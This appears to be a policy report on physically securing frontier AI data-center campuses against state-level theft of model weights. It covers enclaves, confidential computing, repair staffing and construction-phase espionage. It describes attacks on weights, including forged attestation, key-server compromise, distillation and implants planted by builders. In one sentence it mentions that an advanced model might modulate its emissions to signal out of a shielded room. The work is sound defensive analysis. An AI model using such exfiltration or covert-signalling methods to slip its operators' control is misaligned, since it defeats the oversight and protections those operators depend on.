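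The last argument for protecting everything is that nobody knows which halls will need it in five years. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, which is sometimes impossible. That is a strong reason to prepare every hall, but a weaker one to finish and staff them all as Red Zones on the first day. Preparation could include leaving space for vestibules and shielding and routing pipes through a few planned openings.

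### Is an enclave large enough to be useful?

A smaller boundary would let most of the campus open on a commercial schedule. Abilene's buildings entered service in stages over more than a year, so a developer could start using six ordinary buildings while builders and inspectors finished two protected ones. In the example, guards and vetted technicians would look after 1,400 racks instead of 5,600. The system inside would also be simpler, which Thiergart considers essential because every added feature gives attackers something else to exploit.

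These savings depend on how much of the computing can stay outside the enclave. The largest training run sets the enclave's minimum size, because a model in training is as exposed as a finished one. A company that uses three quarters of the campus to train its next model needs an enclave of 24 halls, even if it needs much less space for the rest of the year. It could train on fewer accelerators, but going from 24 halls to 8 would make the run take about three times as long.

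A fixed boundary also wastes capacity. An operator can keep nearly all its racks busy if any rack can run any job, but if racks cannot move between the enclave and ordinary work, some will stand idle when demand shifts. Each tenth of the campus left idle for a year wastes up to $700 million at the reference campus's cost of ownership. But switching racks back and forth is risky. Guo and Tomlinson point out that accelerators with poorly cleared memory can reveal one user's data to the next, and a rack that has spent months among less trusted people may have picked up a hidden device.

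Research done outside the protected area is also at risk. Thiergart notes that a secret method can be a couple of lines of code, and an outbound limit designed to hold back 5 terabytes would not stop that from leaving. RAND lists 44 methods of attack on such secrets and defines five separate security levels for them. A laboratory might reasonably accept a lower level for routine experiments than for weights. But if it moves its best ideas to ordinary halls to save money on physical protection, a rival could steal them and train its own model.

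The answers that leave the enclave are also valuable. In what Guo and Tomlinson call model distillation, an attacker collects many of a model's answers and trains a smaller copy on them. The copy is weaker, but the attacker never has to approach the weights. If ordinary halls store millions of such answers, the enclave protects only part of what the company wants to keep secret. This is probably why the SL5 draft also puts the surrounding research network in Red Zones, even though this gives up most of the savings in floor area.

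Hardened halls therefore look like the most practical of the four designs for a campus that mainly trains the most advanced models. A partial enclave there would grow to include most of the racks anyway, and with hardened halls the offices and plant rooms could stay outside the shielding. A campus that mostly serves customers with older models has much more to gain from a partial enclave. A company that needs to protect one finished model for a few thousand users could leave the campus as it is and build a small separate building.

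## Can tamper-resistant chips replace guarded halls?

A data hall needs guards because the weights sit unencrypted in every rack. If the chips could keep the weights secret even from someone with tools and unsupervised access to the hardware, the boundary to defend would shrink from a building to a chip package a few inches across. Technicians could come and go more freely, and a lab could safely rent computers from a company it did not fully trust.

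The commercial version of this idea is confidential computing. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that it separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. At Abilene, those three would be Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a finished model would run under this arrangement. With details from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the steps are:

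1. The owner encrypts the weights, which can then sit in ordinary storage, and puts the decryption key on a separate key server.
2. A machine in the hall starts a trusted execution environment, a region of processor and memory that even the machine's own operating system cannot read.
3. The machine proves what it is, a step called attestation. Nvidia fuses a secret signing key into each GPU at the factory, and the GPU uses it to sign a report on its identity and firmware. The main processor (CPU) adds measurements of the software.
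4. The key server compares this evidence with known good values. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that environment can open.
5. The environment decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answers.

The key server is an obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account, edits the server's access policy and requests the key. RAND's SL4 conditions avoid this by requiring the environment to generate the key and never release it.

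Attestation also proves only which program is running. Someone still has to check that the program cannot leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that checking each operation separately is not enough, because an attacker could combine permitted operations that are harmless alone into a sequence that leaks them. They suggest having the chip's firmware enforce an approved order, or merging operations into larger blocks that experts have verified.

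The 5-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 18 accelerators, so the links between them have to be encrypted too.

Confidential computing has a small speed penalty, reducing output by 1 to 7.5 percent in Nvidia's tests on a 397-billion-parameter model. A loss of that size across the whole reference campus would cost $70 million to $525 million a year. The tests covered only inference on eight-GPU servers, and training might lose more because the accelerators exchange more data.

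### RAND's sealed module

For SL5, RAND offers two ways to store weights. One is a completely isolated network that may send out no more than 50 gigabytes of data a month. The other is a machine-learning version of a hardware security module, a device that uses a secret key on request but never reveals it. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most important keys in such modules.

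RAND's version of the module would hold the weights themselves inside a tamperproof enclosure. It could run and fine-tune the model but could not output the weights, and hardware rather than signed software would enforce this limit. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches because no person or group could reach the weights except through a few fixed operations. RAND expected every production deployment, including public services, to use such modules.

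Tamper-resistant modules would remove one of the worst restrictions on an SL5 site, the cap on how much data it can send out. RAND suggests that SL4 systems send out no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 5-terabyte model, that is 250 gigabytes, or roughly 2,000 tokens per second, a fifth of what one busy rack might produce. Read literally, the cap also applies to the modules, but it would be much less useful if the hardware could not release weights at all.

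RAND knew of no existing implementation and listed several unanswered questions. One is how much freedom to allow in the model's design and in the loss function, the formula that scores its errors during fine-tuning. Another is how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers or from gradients, the rates of change that guide training. In *y = wx*, for example, the rate at which *y* changes with *x* is *w*, so a module that output such rates would reveal its weights one at a time.

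It is also unclear whether modules should be able to copy weights to one another, which a public service needs to grow, or synchronize them across GPUs during training. RAND says that if the first training run cannot take place inside modules, it must happen in the isolated network, where staff would load the finished weights into a module before the module left. The training halls would then still need full protection.

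The enclosure has no usable specification either. RAND asks for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019), the US government standard it cites, defines only four levels. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3, Revised Draft Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009), a 2007 draft proposed five before NIST went back to four. RAND may have meant Level 4, the highest, but it also warns that meeting the standard might not be enough and advises consulting national security agencies.

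Ordinary security modules are small, but one that held a large model would need at least a quarter of a rack sealed inside it, with pipes to carry away tens of kilowatts of heat. The alternative is to make each accelerator tamper-resistant and encrypt all data sent between accelerators, which is closer to what chipmakers are building.

### What the makers promise

The table compares three generations of Nvidia's confidential computing with the SL5 draft's requirements. The entries for Hopper and Blackwell come from *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), and those for Vera Rubin come from NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* and VentureBeat.

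| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 accelerators | 8 accelerators | 72 accelerators | All that work together in the enclave |
| Links within the group | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| CPU inside the trusted boundary | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | Nvidia's Vera | None; the accelerator controls its own memory |
| Sophisticated physical attack | Excluded | Excluded | No stated protection | Tamper protection required |

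Vera Rubin is the first of the three that could hold the 5-trillion-parameter model in one protected group. Eight accelerators with 288 gigabytes each have only 2.3 terabytes of memory, which is too little for the model.

These products defend well against remote administrators of rented computers. In October 2026, Nvidia launched a version for laboratories that use other companies' servers, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The laboratory operates and checks the machines itself, and the servers' owner stays outside the trusted boundary. For OpenAI at Abilene, this would deal with much of the risk from Oracle's administrators, but not the risk from a technician who can physically tamper with the servers.

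Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks", such as listening in on the connections between components. But Intel or AMD provides the protection for data in the CPU's memory, and both companies say it does not cover such attacks.

Outsiders also have trouble checking Nvidia's security claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only the system's driver is open source, so the researchers had to infer how some of the other parts work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Both teams reported security findings to Nvidia.

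### Physical attacks in 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access and modest equipment to defeat the newest Intel and AMD protections. SecurityWeek reported that it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the CPU's protected environment. Two earlier attacks that year had worked only on systems with an older type of memory.

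Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. The outlet also reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research, and that the software countermeasures the researchers recommended would probably be expensive.

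*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers needed about 15 minutes to produce false evidence that passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. A key server that accepts such evidence will send the decryption key to a machine the attacker controls.

An owner can reduce this danger by releasing keys only to machines it has installed itself. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar proposal from the company Opaque, although Opaque's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The protection still depends on guards keeping attackers away from the approved machines.

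### Which measures could a site relax?

The chips now on sale would not let a site facing state-level attackers safely relax any of the measures inside the hall. Fifteen minutes is much shorter than an ordinary repair, so the two-person rule matters as much as before.

Chips that fully met the SL5 draft would change more. If weights left an accelerator only in encrypted form, the storage and network rooms would hold no readable weights, and the people who maintain those rooms would need less vetting. An escort might be enough for a visiting technician where the draft now requires two authorized people in the room. RAND's weekly device inspections apply to the isolated network, so on a literal reading, a site that used sealed modules instead of that network could do without the 140 inspectors estimated earlier.

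Guards would still be necessary because a state can buy the same chips and practice on them. At Foxconn's estimate of $9.1 million per rack, the SL5 attacker could use its $1 billion budget to buy more than 100 racks and take them apart in its own laboratory. It could not buy a copy of the hall and its guards to practice on. The two defenses also work well together. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the keys protecting GPU memory disappear when the GPU resets, so a thief would gain little by stealing a switched-off rack. The attacker has to work on a live machine inside the hall, and the longer the chip withstands tampering, the more time guards have to arrive.

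RAND's rules are another reason not to replace guarded halls with sealed chips. An SL5 organization must maintain eight independent layers of security, each expected to hold even if all the others fail, and the replacement would add one layer while removing another. A flaw in the chip's design would also affect all 400,000 accelerators at once.

Shielding is the hardest measure to give up, because a chip's activity affects its power use and radio emissions however strong its seal is. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure these signals. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary its emissions to send messages out. They require rack enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Chips designed to leak less might justify a lower figure.

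Part of the risk would also move to the chipmaker. The draft's accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so a spy who obtained the signing key could bypass the other protections, as could one who altered the design at the factory. None of these features would protect the chillers from sabotage or keep research secrets safe on an employee's workstation.

### When could suitable chips arrive?

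Nvidia has quickly improved the protection built into its chips. It released an early version for Hopper in July 2023, documented encrypted links for Blackwell in August 2025 and extended protection to a full rack with Vera Rubin. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* put that launch in fall 2026. The remaining requirements are harder to meet, especially resistance to someone who opens the chip.

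Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, but they list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. The features have to be in the chip design before tapeout, when the chipmaker sends it to the factory. If a vendor accepted the full list at the start of 2027, and we assume two years to finish the design and one more to reach volume production, the chips would arrive around the start of 2030. They could come sooner if a vendor has already begun, but a laboratory planning a site today can't count on that.

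Chips already installed will almost certainly never fully qualify. No update can add tamper sensors to a finished package or give an accelerator control over memory that its design leaves to the CPU. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Intel cannot repair the affected memory encryption with an update. Abilene's racks may not support the existing features, because they use Nvidia's Grace CPUs and, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the features require Intel or AMD processors.

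An operator could put older racks in sealed cabinets with sensors that erase the cryptographic keys when someone opens the door. That would protect against a quick intrusion, but every repair would break the seal, and the chips would be no harder to attack once the cabinet was open. Replacing the computers at the reference campus with tamper-resistant ones would cost about $21 billion, so most operators would wait until the old ones were due for replacement. The operator of a campus that opens before 2030 should therefore plan to rely on guarded halls for at least the first generation of accelerators.

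## How often do technicians have to reach the accelerators?

Accelerators break down often enough to need repairs every day. Judging by the failure rates that operators have published for smaller clusters, technicians on the reference campus would probably make 100 to 200 visits a day to the racks. The halls would be easier to protect if fewer people needed to enter them.

### Failure rates

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, or 35 percent (the paper prints 30.1 percent, which doesn't match its own count), and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused another 72, or 17 percent. Meta attributed about 78 percent of all the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the overall rate, a year of training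 would bring 17 interruptions for every 100 GPUs.

Meta has since had a lower rate of interruptions on a larger job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is 10.5 a year per 100 GPUs. Memory was the largest cause, at 23 percent of interruptions, while faulty GPU processors had dropped to 7 percent. Meta credits earlier fixes and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs.

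However, the same paper puts the failure rate for a 100,000-GPU job at one every 18 minutes. That is 29 failures a year per 100 GPUs, almost three times the rate of the smaller job. A job that spans several buildings depends on more network equipment, which might explain part of the gap.

Newer chips don't seem to be more reliable. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, or 22 a year per 100 GPUs. With so few events, the true rate could be between about 13 and 36.

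Failure rates are usually highest when equipment is new. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs where engineers cut the daily rate of hardware failures from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by targeting recurring faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training-failure rate of Meta's new AMD accelerators fell by more than half from its peak. An operator could therefore run test jobs for a few weeks before loading any weights, so that the period with the most repairs passes before there is anything to steal. A technician could still plant a device during that period for later use.

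None of these rates comes from 72-GPU racks like those at Abilene, which may be less reliable. Patel and Nishball wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) that the copper backplane connecting the GPUs in an early version of these racks was still unreliable after extensive testing, and that the tools for diagnosing it were poor.

### Restart or repair?

Software handles most interruptions without anyone entering the hall, by moving the job to healthy machines and restarting it from the last checkpoint. The Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention only three times. But the broken machine may still need a repair after the job recovers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 89 of 99 failures as resolved automatically. Failed switches caused most of the faults in the links between GPUs in that deployment, and someone may still have had to replace the switches later.

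Lablup sorts GPU error codes by remedy. After a contained memory error, restarting the software is enough. Errors on the links between GPUs require a GPU reset, and a GPU that has lost its connection inside the server requires a reboot. An operator can do all of this remotely, so a technician is needed mainly when the fault returns. Faults tend to return to the same machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job.

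Cables and optical transceivers more often need a technician to clean, reseat (unplug and plug back in) or replace them. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the Chinese cloud company Alibaba found that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their first switch failed each month. With one such link per accelerator, the reference campus would have seven or eight failures a day. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation in which each link lasts five years on average, which would mean 219 failures a day on the campus, 29 times as many. Alibaba's figure is more convincing because it comes from measurements.

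Cooling is the least certain category. Meta attributed only 2 of the 678 interruptions in its 32,000-GPU job to system cooling, but a liquid-cooled rack has many joints that can leak, and someone must get on site quickly when one does.

Estimates of the share of faults that need a technician vary widely. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) followed 128 second-hand GPUs for a year and found that 8 of 58 incidents, or 14 percent, needed a new part. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 23 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs (both cited in Kim, Kim and Kim, *Leto*, 2026). The remaining 77 and 27 percent are upper limits for physical repairs, because a remote reset would fix some of those failures too. The calculation below assumes that half of all faults need a technician.

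### From faults to staff

A repair often takes more than one visit. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's repair process. A faulty machine goes through many hours of tests, and then software picks a suspected part from more than 100 replaceable ones. A technician reseats or swaps that part, and the tests start again. If the machine still fails, the cycle repeats. For a faulty CPU, the technician first reseats it, then swaps it, then swaps the motherboard.

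Reseating works about half the time. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), which covers network cards in Meta's general-purpose servers, reports success rates of 39 percent for a supplier's card and 63 percent for Meta's own. If each visit has an even chance of fixing the fault, a repair takes two visits on average.

For the reference campus, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Ten faults a year per 100 accelerators, close to the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, make 40,000 faults a year, or 110 a day.
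2. Half of them need a technician, which leaves 55 repairs a day.
3. At two visits each, technicians make 110 visits a day, or three to four per hall.
4. If a visit takes two hours, including entry checks and paperwork, the two-person rule makes that 440 person-hours a day.
5. If leave, training and handovers leave each person 30 hours a week for repairs, the campus needs about 100 vetted technicians across all shifts.

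The two-hour visit and the 30-hour week are assumptions. Staff numbers rise in proportion to the fault rate:

| Faults a year per 100 accelerators | Where such a rate comes from | Visits a day | Person-hours a day | Vetted technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The BlueLM cluster once mature, if its rate counts eight-GPU servers | 55 | 220 | 50 |
| 10 | Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 110 | 440 | 100 |
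| 20 | Between the Llama 3 run and Lablup's cluster | 220 | 880 | 200 |
| 30 | Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 330 | 1,320 | 310 |
| 60 | IBM's highest rate, if it counts accelerators | 660 | 2,630 | 610 |

The last row is probably too high. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM. If those are percentages of eight-GPU servers, which is how operators usually count repairs, even the 5 percent rate is only 7.5 failures a year per 100 accelerators. Twenty per 100 accelerators seems a prudent figure for the first year and ten for later years, which gives the range of 100 to 200 visits a day.

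At the low end, staffing depends more on coverage than on faults. Keeping two technicians in each of the eight buildings around the clock takes about 90 people, even if nothing breaks. The eight-hall enclave described earlier would need about 25 technicians at the middle rate of ten if its crew moves between halls.

Half of these technicians, or 50 to 100 people, are needed because of the two-person rule. Their pay and the time it takes to clear them matter more than the repair work, which is small for a campus of this size.

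RAND's weekly device inspections would require opening all 5,600 racks every week, or 800 a day, which is about four to seven times the number of repair visits. Each inspection could find an implant, but it also puts two more people within reach of the equipment. Monthly checks at random times, with tamper-evident seals and cameras in between, would reduce the openings to fewer than 200 a day.

### What goes in and what comes out

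At the middle rate, people carry tools into the halls 40,000 times a year. If half of the 20,000 yearly repairs require a new part, 10,000 parts also enter the halls each year, and a spy could have altered any of them beforehand.

An operator can make it harder to target a particular machine with a tampered spare part by buying a large stock of spares with the original order, keeping it inside the protected area and drawing parts at random, so that outsiders can't predict where a given part will go. Inspecting 10,000 parts a year at two person-hours each would take about 13 staff. They could weigh and X-ray each part, compare it with a known good sample and check its firmware, but they would probably miss a change made inside a chip.

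Many repairers don't work for the company whose weights are at risk. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a cluster of about 2,000 new accelerators, repair times depended mainly on when an outside servicing company could come. Many of IBM's failures also required the vendor's help. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that short-term local contractors often do routine maintenance in data centers that several companies share. They warn that a technician with regular access could plant surveillance equipment or replace components with altered ones. A single-tenant American campus can choose its contractors more carefully, but a state has years to get someone hired.

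Parts that technicians remove may hold secrets. Storage drives are the obvious danger because they keep data without power, and that data may include checkpoints. A failed drive may be impossible to wipe. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that left drives stuck in read-only mode, so their data could still be read but not overwritten. Encryption helps if the key was never on the drive. Otherwise the drive has to be destroyed on site.

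Accelerators are less of a problem because their working memory loses its contents once the power is off. But a state laboratory with plenty of time might extract the secret signing key from a discarded Nvidia GPU, which could let a fake machine pass as an approved one. The owner should therefore remove a GPU from the approved list as soon as it leaves the rack, and preferably destroy it.

Destroying replaced accelerators instead of returning them could cost the campus about $215 million a year. This assumes that half of the 10,000 swapped parts are accelerators and that the manufacturer replaces them for free only when it gets the old ones back. It also assumes a price of $43,000 per accelerator, which is the $3.1 million that Patel and Nishball give for a rack, divided equally among its accelerators. The cost would double if technicians had to replace a board with two accelerators each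 time.

Destroying failed parts also destroys evidence. A failed part may be the only sign that someone tampered with a machine, and manufacturers need to examine failed parts to find out what went wrong. Vetted staff could examine a sample in an on-site laboratory before two people check the serial numbers and watch the shredding. Without the serial number check, a thief could hand over a worthless part for destruction and keep the real one.

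### Fewer visits

Better diagnosis is probably the cheapest way to reduce visits, because the campus gives up no computing power. In Meta's network-card repairs, automated diagnosis found the true cause only 31 to 49 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues report that Google's newer diagnostic system cut the average time machines were out of service by 18 percent for GPUs and 16 percent for Google's own accelerators, but they don't give the number of visits. If better diagnosis raised the chance of fixing a fault in one visit from 50 to 80 percent, the campus would need 69 visits a day instead of 110.

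Technicians could do all of a hall's repairs in one weekly entry. Each hall would have about 24 visits' worth of work waiting, which 12 pairs of technicians could finish in four hours. With one such crew on duty at a time, all 32 halls would take 128 of the week's 168 hours. The total work would stay the same, but there would be 32 supervised entries a week instead of 770 separate visits.

Faulty machines would wait an average of three and a half days for a technician's first visit. At the campus's cost of ownership, the lost computing would be worth about $13 million a year if each fault disables four accelerators, or $240 million if each fault idles a whole rack. Some of that delay is already normal, since repairs to Meta's network cards took 126 to 198 hours on average.

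The operator could also clear the weights from a hall before each window, so that nobody works beside a running model. Four idle hours a week would take away 2.4 percent of capacity, worth about $170 million a year. A large training run would have to continue without the hall. Salpekar and colleagues describe software that allows this by dividing the GPUs into groups, so that the other groups keep training when one drops out. On 98,000 GPUs, the software cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three.

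An operator can leave failed parts in place and wait longer between repairs if each rack has spare accelerators. If jobs use 64 of a rack's 72, the other eight can replace ones that fail. At the middle rate, a rack has an average of 3.6 faults a year that need a technician. If faults occur at random and each disables one accelerator, about 99 percent of racks would last a full year without a visit. If each fault disables a tray of four, about 6 percent of racks would need more than their eight spares within three months.

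Eight spares in 72 is 11 percent of capacity, worth about $780 million a year. Operators already keep spares, so much of this is not an extra cost of security. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers were spares. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Google's Ironwood system can run four large jobs on 128 blocks of accelerators, with 16 more as spares, also 11 percent of the total.

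Without spares inside the rack, delaying repairs reduces usable capacity much more. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) calculates that if software needs complete groups of 64 GPUs, a cluster with 0.1 percent of its GPUs out of service can use only 94 percent of its capacity. The reference campus would reach 0.1 percent about a week after repairs stopped.

Keeping people out may also prevent some faults. Microsoft sealed servers in an underwater capsule called Natick for two years and made no repairs. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Possible explanations are the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people bumping equipment and pulling cables. Nobody knows how much each contributed, and those servers were very different from liquid-cooled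 racks of accelerators.

Technicians could also roll out the whole faulty rack and repair it in a workshop. If they did this for all 55 daily repairs and each rack was away for a week, the campus would need about 385 spare racks, costing $1.2 billion. If each rack had enough spares inside it to need swapping only once a year, about 107 extra racks would be enough, costing $330 million. The workshop would have to be inside the protected area, since each rack contains 72 signing keys. Disconnecting the cooling, power and network cables might cause new faults, so this method suits backplane failures better than routine repairs.

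Reseating hardware and cable work are the best candidates for automation. Microsoft's *CRAFT* team has built a robot that removed and replaced all the connectors on a switch from a GB200 rack, and is developing a tool that parts dense cables to reach a port. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta is testing robots from three companies for swapping cables, restarting servers and reseating hardware. If a robot made the first attempt at every repair, human visits would fall by about half, from 110 to 55 a day. But a robot with cameras, a network connection and the strength to pull out parts is also a target, because a hacker who controlled it could tamper with machines without entering the building.

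Escorting contractors doesn't reduce the number of visits, and it barely reduces the number of vetted staff needed. If each contractor needs two company employees as escorts, 110 visits a day still take 440 hours of vetted employees' time, plus 220 hours of the contractors' time. An escort who doesn't know the hardware can't tell a proper repair from sabotage. It would be better to train the vetted pairs to do routine repairs themselves and call in the manufacturer's technicians only for faults the pairs can't fix.

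## Can a site be secured while thousands of people are building it?

Thousands of people work on a campus before vetted technicians take over a data hall, and many of them handle the hall's walls, pipes and cables. A developer can't check that many workers closely enough to rule out a foreign agent, but it can keep most of them away from the rooms that will hold the model weights, provided it chooses those rooms before the walls go up.

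### Large crews and live halls

Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*, reported a crew of 6,400 at Abilene in September 2025. For Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, the company's *One Year In* (2025) gave an expected peak of 5,000 workers by June 2026. After Meta enlarged the project, WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026) put the figure at about 7,500. Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, mentions about 700 union tradespeople for that project, which may not include everyone on the site.

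Workers also move easily between employers. A master electrician in Abilene told CNBC that one local company had lost 42 workers in a day and that data-center jobs paid at least three times what he could offer, according to Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). A trade association estimates that the US construction industry needs 349,000 more workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. To help fill the gap, Meta pays people to take a five-week course that ends with a guaranteed job on one of its sites, Louisiana Radio Network reports. A spy with no building experience might therefore be on a site within two months of applying. If one person in a thousand would work for a foreign service, as in the earlier example, a crew of 6,400 would include about six of them.

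Many of these workers are still on site when the first halls start running. When Goldman visited Abilene, the campus was half finished, and the companies were showing journalists halls with tens of thousands of GPUs. Hunt and McAfee (2026), in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, still described the project as under construction the following August. The overlap at Abilene lasted more than a year, and at Richland Parish it could last much longer. Hochtief, whose subsidiary Turner is building that campus, says interior work has begun in the first buildings. The campus will eventually have up to 11 buildings, according to Red River Radio's *Even During Construction of Meta’s $50 Billion “Hyperion” for Emergence of Superintelligence* (2026), and KPEL reports that Meta expects the whole site to be operational by 2036.

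### What a builder can leave behind

Planting a device is easier during construction than in a running hall, where a technician has to get past guards, a search and a colleague. A builder can hide one behind the wallboard, wire it to the permanent power supply and never return. Inside the room's shielding, the device would pick up much stronger signals than a receiver outside the fence would. It would still need a way to send data out, but an encryption key is so short that a very slow channel would be enough.

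A builder can also help a spy without leaving any electronics behind. A metal wire left off the drawings and run through a shielded wall can carry signals out of the room. An inspector might catch it by measuring how much radio energy escapes, but the spy can leave the wire disconnected until after the inspection. For sabotage, a weakened pipe joint or a badly set circuit breaker might be enough, and either could pass for poor workmanship.

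### The embassy in Moscow

The US embassy in Moscow shows how hard it is to repair a building that hostile builders have bugged. *Cleaning the Bug House* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2012) recounts how Soviet workers began the new office building in 1979, under an agreement that let them cast concrete parts off site with no Americans watching. They hid listening devices in the concrete, altered reinforcing bars to work as transmitters, and buried a power source in a wall. They also added loose diodes, wrenches and pipes to confuse electronic scanners and metal detectors.

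The Americans had 20 to 30 Navy Seabees, who are military construction specialists, on site to watch 800 or more Soviet workers, or one Seabee for every 27 to 40 workers. When American workers built the Soviet embassy in Washington, about 30 Soviet officials watched about 100 of them. The Soviets inspected all materials, accepted only concrete poured on site, and marked rooms on their plans as "office space". The American plans named the offices, so the builders knew where to put the bugs.

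A team from the National Security Agency found serious weaknesses in the new U.S. embassy building in Moscow in 1982, but work continued until August 1985, when the building was 65 percent complete. In 1987 the Senate intelligence committee recommended demolition, while former defense secretary James Schlesinger proposed replacing only the top three of the eight floors. President Reagan backed demolition in 1988. The Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State* estimated that replacing the building would take up to 45 months and $300 million. *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned that the State Department's $270 million estimate might be too low.

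In December 1991, the head of the KGB handed the American ambassador the plans for the bugging system. The ambassador replied that people would assume the KGB had left a quarter of the bugs out. Congress eventually approved $240 million for a version of Schlesinger's idea. Workers with top-secret clearances demolished the building down to the sixth-floor slab and put four new floors and a penthouse on top, using materials that armed Americans had escorted from Finland. The lower floors were used for public functions and other low-security work. The embassy opened in May 2000, almost 21 years after construction began, and cost more than $370 million.

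An American AI campus is much easier to protect than the Moscow building was, because a foreign service has to get its people hired there, while the Soviet state supplied the whole workforce and the concrete in Moscow. The expense of the Moscow repair is still a warning. The Senate committee counted $23 million already invested in the office building when it recommended demolition, and the repair cost about ten times as much (in later dollars). A company that found an implant in one finished hall would have to wonder whether the other 31 halls had them too, and even a confession from the spy might not settle that.

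### Rules for building a SCIF

The US government's rules for building SCIFs are strict abroad and fairly light at home. The table compares the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rules for sites inside the United States with those for countries where the State Department rates the threat of technical spying as high or critical. The overseas column covers SCIFs outside diplomatic control.

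| | Inside the United States | In high-threat countries |
|---|---|---|
| Construction security plan | Accrediting official approves it before the contract is awarded | The same |
| General construction | US citizens preferred; permanent residents allowed; others with extra precautions | US citizens and US firms; uncleared workers give personal details and fingerprints |
| Closing and finishing the walls | No clearance required | Top Secret clearance |
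| Site controls | Identity checks, random searches, barriers and vehicle inspections to consider | Guards and badges required |
| Surveillance staff | Not normally required | Watch uncleared workers, starting with work on neighboring areas |
| Building materials | Overseas rules do not apply | Random selection or inspection, secure transport and guarded storage |

The standard behind these specifications, *ICS 705-1*, requires surveillance technicians only outside the United States, and only when contractors lack clearances. Thiergart and colleagues describe the finished enclosure of a Red Zone, but their construction rules do not cover who builds it. A company in Texas could therefore follow the domestic rules with an ordinary crew, which would be a weak defense against the state-level attacker in the SL5 draft. The overseas rules are closer to what is needed against such an attacker, but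 most of them do not work for a crew of thousands.

**The security plan** is the easiest to scale up, because one document can cover any number of workers, but it is hard to write early enough. The specifications advise settling security before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts, when a developer may not yet know which company will use the halls or how sensitive its models will be. The plan also has to protect the drawings. Crusoe's filing with Texas regulators already discloses the floor area and wall materials of one Abilene building, and subcontractors need far more detail than that. A developer can at least leave each room's purpose off the drawings, as the Soviets did.

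**Checks on workers** are manageable if they cover only identity, fingerprints and criminal records. The overseas rules also ask the site security manager to report anyone who leaves under unusual circumstances, but such departures are a poor warning sign in a labor market where dozens of people can change employers in a day. Searching workers is harder. If 6,400 people arrived in the same hour and each search took a minute, the gates would need 107 lanes. Searching one person in twenty would take six lanes, but a spy could carry in a device in pieces over several weeks.

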